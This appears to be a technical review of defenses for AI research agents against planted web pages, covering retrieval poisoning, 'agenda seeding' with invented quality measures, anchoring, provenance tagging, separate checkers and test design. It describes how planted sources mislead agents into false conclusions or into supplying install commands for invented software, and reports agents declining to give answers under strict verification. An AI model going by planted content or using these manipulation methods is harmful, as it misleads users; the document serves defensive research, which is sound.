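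Using a different model as the checker is probably also safer. Chen and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology, and had GPT-5.4 mini rate the same answers without knowing whether anyone had planted anything misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models gave their misled answers an average of 0.61, while GPT-5.4 mini gave them 0.30. When the planter had failed to mislead the model, the two ratings differed by only 0.05, so GPT-5.4 mini was not simply a harsher rater.

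During the merge, the agent counts all the origins it can't identify as one. Two anonymous websites therefore count as a single origin, even if nothing connects them. This will sometimes discard real agreement between independent sources, which matters more for restaurant reviews than for plant closures.

The agent verifies an origin by confirming who made the statement and that they were in a position to know. One verified origin can be enough, as with the text of a law on a government website. In the chemical-plant case, the only origin for the closure is the press release, and nobody can say who issued it, so the agent marks the closure unverified. The report can still mention that an anonymous website announced it.

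However, the agent shouldn't leave the release out of its reasoning. The chance of closure was between 7% and 13% with the release, and the same calculation without it gives 2% to 4%. That lower range is too confident, because even an anonymous release is weak evidence. The agent can avoid this overconfidence by working out the conclusion both ways. Here the plant is probably open either way, so the agent can say so and give the wider range.

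The developer or user should decide in advance which questions need a person's approval, based on the harm a wrong answer could do. The agent's suspicion is a poor trigger because an agent fooled by planted information won't be suspicious. Requests for approval also have to be rare enough for the person to read them properly. Approval makes most sense before the agent acts on its findings, for example by installing software, since GPT-5.4 mini supplied the install command for an invented add-on every time.

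Only some of this design has experimental support:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Log of claims and criteria | Inference from intelligence practice, mainly the fabricator notice that nobody attached to the report |
| Separate checker | Zhu and colleagues tested a claim-by-claim checker, but it worked from the whole report; hiding the draft is an inference |
| Merging by origin | Luo and colleagues tested a simpler method that counts websites |
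| Rule for decisive claims | Luo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested similar rules, but only as instructions |
| Human decision | Inference from intelligence practice |

Luo and colleagues list 12 classes of defense for research agents, and neither a log of claims nor human approval is among them.

### Answering from each source separately

Another approach stops a planted page from influencing how the model reads the honest ones. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages once and a model answers from them. Their system, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. It then counts how many answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords alone. One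 planted passage can corrupt only one of the separate answers, however persuasive it is.

This makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage. For 38% of the questions in one test set, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever an attacker wrote, provided the attacker controlled no more than a fixed number of passages, typically one in ten. With no attack, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for a system without the defense. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, are now very old, but the guarantee comes from the counting and doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

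The guarantee depends on useful honest passages outnumbering planted ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone, and that an attacker is unlikely to control most of a trusted search engine's top results. The second claim is reasonable for a popular subject but not for an obscure one. In the plant case, three pages would point to "closed", the newspaper item would point to "open" and the filing would give no direct answer, so the count would be three to one for closure. If the agent merged reports with the same origin before counting, it would be one to one.

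Later systems try not to rely on most of the first search results being trustworthy. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also has the model answer from each document separately, but treats the answers only as candidates. The system adds each candidate to the question and searches again, excluding the documents that produced the candidates. The model then removes unsupported claims from the new documents and combines the rest with what it already knows. Before each of these steps, a filter discards documents that share too few words with the query, or suspiciously many.

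The second search is an improvement because a planted document can't serve as its own confirmation. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the new documents may be planted too. A query that includes the planter's answer seems especially likely to return his other pages, as happened when people asked about the Apollo-9 by name.

Wei and colleagues also describe TrustRAG, which groups documents with similar meanings and treats tight groups as possibly planted. They found that planted documents were often close in meaning to honest ones, so similarity alone can't separate the two. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proves an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. Its stated aim is to minimize successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a level the user chooses, so that a system can't score well by refusing to answer.

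### Keeping later searches close to the question

RobustRAG's guarantee covers one round of retrieval, as Luo and colleagues point out, whereas a research agent uses what it reads in one round to plan the next. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm planted claims cause by influencing the plan of GPT Researcher, an open-source agent. They calculated an infection rate, the share of a report's claims that matched planted ones, and gave explanations and interpretations more weight than single facts.

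The researchers first fixed the list of subtasks to the one from runs with one planted document. The infection rate stayed at 14.1% when they raised the number of planted documents in the later searches from one to five. When they instead used the subtasks from runs with five planted documents, the rate was 22.8% with one planted document in the later searches and 29.5% with five. Extra planted documents raised the rate only when the agent was asking questions that led to them.

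The software stores the user's question and puts it back into the prompt whenever the agent draws lessons from its reading or proposes new subtasks. Pan and colleagues call this defense root query anchoring. On ten questions with five planted documents each, it cut the infection rate from 38.5% to 18.3%. The reports' quality score rose from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because it rewards staying on the subject.

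Anchoring also did better than three other defenses on the same questions. Fetching more pages brought the infection rate to 23.9%, paraphrasing to 24.6%, and discarding text to which a language model assigns low probability to 29.3%. Ten questions are too few to rank these methods with much confidence, but anchoring adds little enough overhead to include anyway.

Anchoring relies on planted material leading away from the user's question. Pan and colleagues note that someone who writes planted documents to match the original question can still get them into the evidence. In the plant case, anchoring would not stop the press release, because it is about exactly what the user asked.

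### When planted pages change the criteria

Luo and colleagues exploited that weakness in their November 2026 experiment, which comprised 3,520 runs in an offline sandbox. The planted pages introduced an invented measure of quality on which the planter's product led, but never claimed that the product was the best. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding. The planter's product was actually the third best of five, but the agent ranked it first in 16% of reports when it had 18 honest pages, and in 28% when it had six. With no planted pages, the agents chose the best product every time.

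Direct praise mostly failed because honest reviews contradicted it, but no honest page contradicts an invented measure, because honest reviewers haven't heard of it. Even so, a model can evidently repeat a planted idea without basing its ranking on it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the measure in every report, but made the planter's product its top pick in only 2.5% of runs with many honest pages and 7.5% with few. Qwen3.8-Flash picked it more often, in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs respectively.

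Luo and colleagues then tried four defenses on these two models, with 160 runs for each figure:

| Defense | Planter's product on top, with planting | Best product on top, with planting | Best product on top, no planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Detecting injected instructions | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Instruction to verify | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
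| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

Their query anchoring, which differed from Pan and colleagues' method, calculated how similar in meaning each follow-up search was to the user's question and discarded the least similar. The cut-off removed 39% of the searches for the invented measure and 9% of ordinary ones. A stricter cut-off would have removed many more legitimate searches, because a question about how to judge a product is relevant to which product to buy. In many runs, the planted pages had also appeared in the first round, before any follow-up searches.

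The instruction to verify told the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust measures that only a few of them reported, and rely only on claims with several independent sources. This more than halved the planter's success, but the agent also chose the best product less often, with or without planted pages. The agent often avoided the wrong answer by naming no top pick, which it did in 12.5% of runs without planted pages and 22.5% of runs with them. The design above has a similar rule for decisive claims, so a developer should expect that agent to leave some questions unanswered too.

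In provenance tagging, the software tags the pages found by a follow-up search if that search depends on a named concept that only one website has mentioned so far. The agent must not let a claim or criterion decide the conclusion if only tagged pages support it, because pages found by searching for one site's idea will all mention that idea and so can't confirm that it matters.

Tagging prevented eight of the planter's 32 successes and caused no new ones. The agent never lost a correct top pick in runs without planting, and the software tagged few searches wrongly. But it tagged anything in only 21% of the runs with planted pages, because the invented measure had often already appeared on more than one site. When Luo and colleagues deliberately introduced the measure on two sites, tagging lowered the planter's success only from 18.8% to 17.5%, because the software counted the websites where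 the measure appeared instead of its separate origins.

In the five-step design, the agent would log the claim that the invented measure matters. It would count two unknown sites as one unidentified origin, so the measure could not decide the ranking. That should close this gap, though a planter could still get a real reviewer to repeat the idea. The design also needs to be tested before anyone assumes it works.

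### Checking before and after research

Tests by Zhu and colleagues show how a separate checker can fail. The DeerFlow agent adopted false conclusions in 60–76% of cases, depending on the model, and in 15–62% when it was instructed to verify and its finished report was also checked claim by claim. The 62% came from Intern-S1-Pro, which did slightly better with only the instruction (57%) or only the check (58%). Those differences of four or five percentage points could easily be chance, but adding the check to the instruction did not help this model.

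The checking agent kept the claims it found support for, corrected those it found contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest. But it used the same model as the original agent and searched the same contaminated results. The test is fair because planted pages would still be online when a checker searched. Using a different search provider, using a different model, or barring the checker from reusing the first agent's pages might each help, but these suggestions are inferred from the failure and were not tested.

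### What the checks cost

The cautionary prompt in HAE-GEO increased the number of tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, by an average of 24.5%, ranging from 9% for GLM-5.2 to 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents also made 1.8 more searches and page visits per question. GLM-4.7-Flash used more tokens but still endorsed invented brands in about half of the runs in which it saw them.

When there were planted pages, all ten models' answers also became less useful, with scores falling by between 0.01 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. Without planted pages, scores rose for four models, fell for five and stayed the same for one. In Luo and colleagues' sandbox, the detector for injected instructions increased token use by 69%, the most of any defense, and did nothing against agenda seeding. Provenance tagging increased token use by about 1%.

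A developer can save money by checking only the claims that could change a report's conclusion. If a report makes 40 claims and each check takes three searches, checking them all takes 120 searches, but checking the five that could change the conclusion takes 15. This works only if the right five are picked, so the software should remove each claim in turn and test whether the conclusion changes, instead of having the model rate the claims' importance.

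Chen and colleagues warn that "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers" when cheaper models are worse at resisting planted pages and users can't tell. They want basic source checks at every price, especially for questions about health, money and law.

### An acceptance test

Before releasing a defense, a developer needs to know whether it stops planted conclusions and whether it spoils honest answers. SafeSearch, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues (2026), is a good model for testing the first. As Luo and colleagues describe it, it adds one unreliable website, written by a language model, to real search results, so that every agent sees the same planted evidence. It has 300 cases in five risk categories. Attacks succeeded in up to 90.5% of cases, and misinformation that was hard to verify did the most harm.

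For the second half, the developer runs every question on the same saved search results without the planted page. Each question then needs four runs, one for each combination of with or without the planted page and with or without the defense. The runs without the planted page show how often the defense makes the agent reject a true claim, deny that a real product exists or refuse a question it could have answered. Some of the questions should have true answers that look suspicious, such as a real company whose website is six weeks old, so that a defense that rejects everything new doesn't pass.

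The testers should also know how the defense works and try to get around it. Luo and colleagues found almost no such tests among the 14 defense studies in their survey, yet one extra website was enough to defeat their own defense.

Pairing the runs reduces the number of questions needed, because each question serves as its own comparison. McNemar's test, which Luo and colleagues used, considers only the questions on which the two versions of the agent differ. Let b be the share of questions on which only the undefended agent adopts the planted conclusion, and c the share on which only the defended agent does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is roughly:

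n = (1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)²

Suppose the developer hopes to cut adoption from 20% to 10%, and expects the defense to rescue 12% of the questions and spoil 2%:

n = (1.96 × √0.14 + 0.84 × √0.13)² / 0.1² ≈ 108

With separate questions for each version, the developer would need about 200 for each, or 400 in all.

False rejections need a larger sample, because the developer has to rule out a small loss. Suppose that the defense really does no harm overall, but that chance makes 4% of the questions come out right only with it and another 4% only without it. For an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 percentage points, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

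n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.08 / 0.05² ≈ 198

About 200 questions would therefore cover both halves, for a total of 800 runs. The questions all have to be different. Luo and colleagues' 160 runs per figure covered only 20 kinds of product, so they are weaker evidence about a new kind of product than 160 separate questions would be.

The developer should set the pass mark before seeing any results, and it should have two parts, like the aim of *PRA-RAG*. One reasonable mark requires a defense to at least halve the adoption of planted conclusions and lose no more than 5 points of accuracy when nobody has planted anything. None of the four defenses that Luo and colleagues tried against agenda seeding would pass. The instruction to verify cut the planter's success by more than half but lost almost 14 points of accuracy, while provenance tagging lost no accuracy but cut the planter's success by only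 a quarter.
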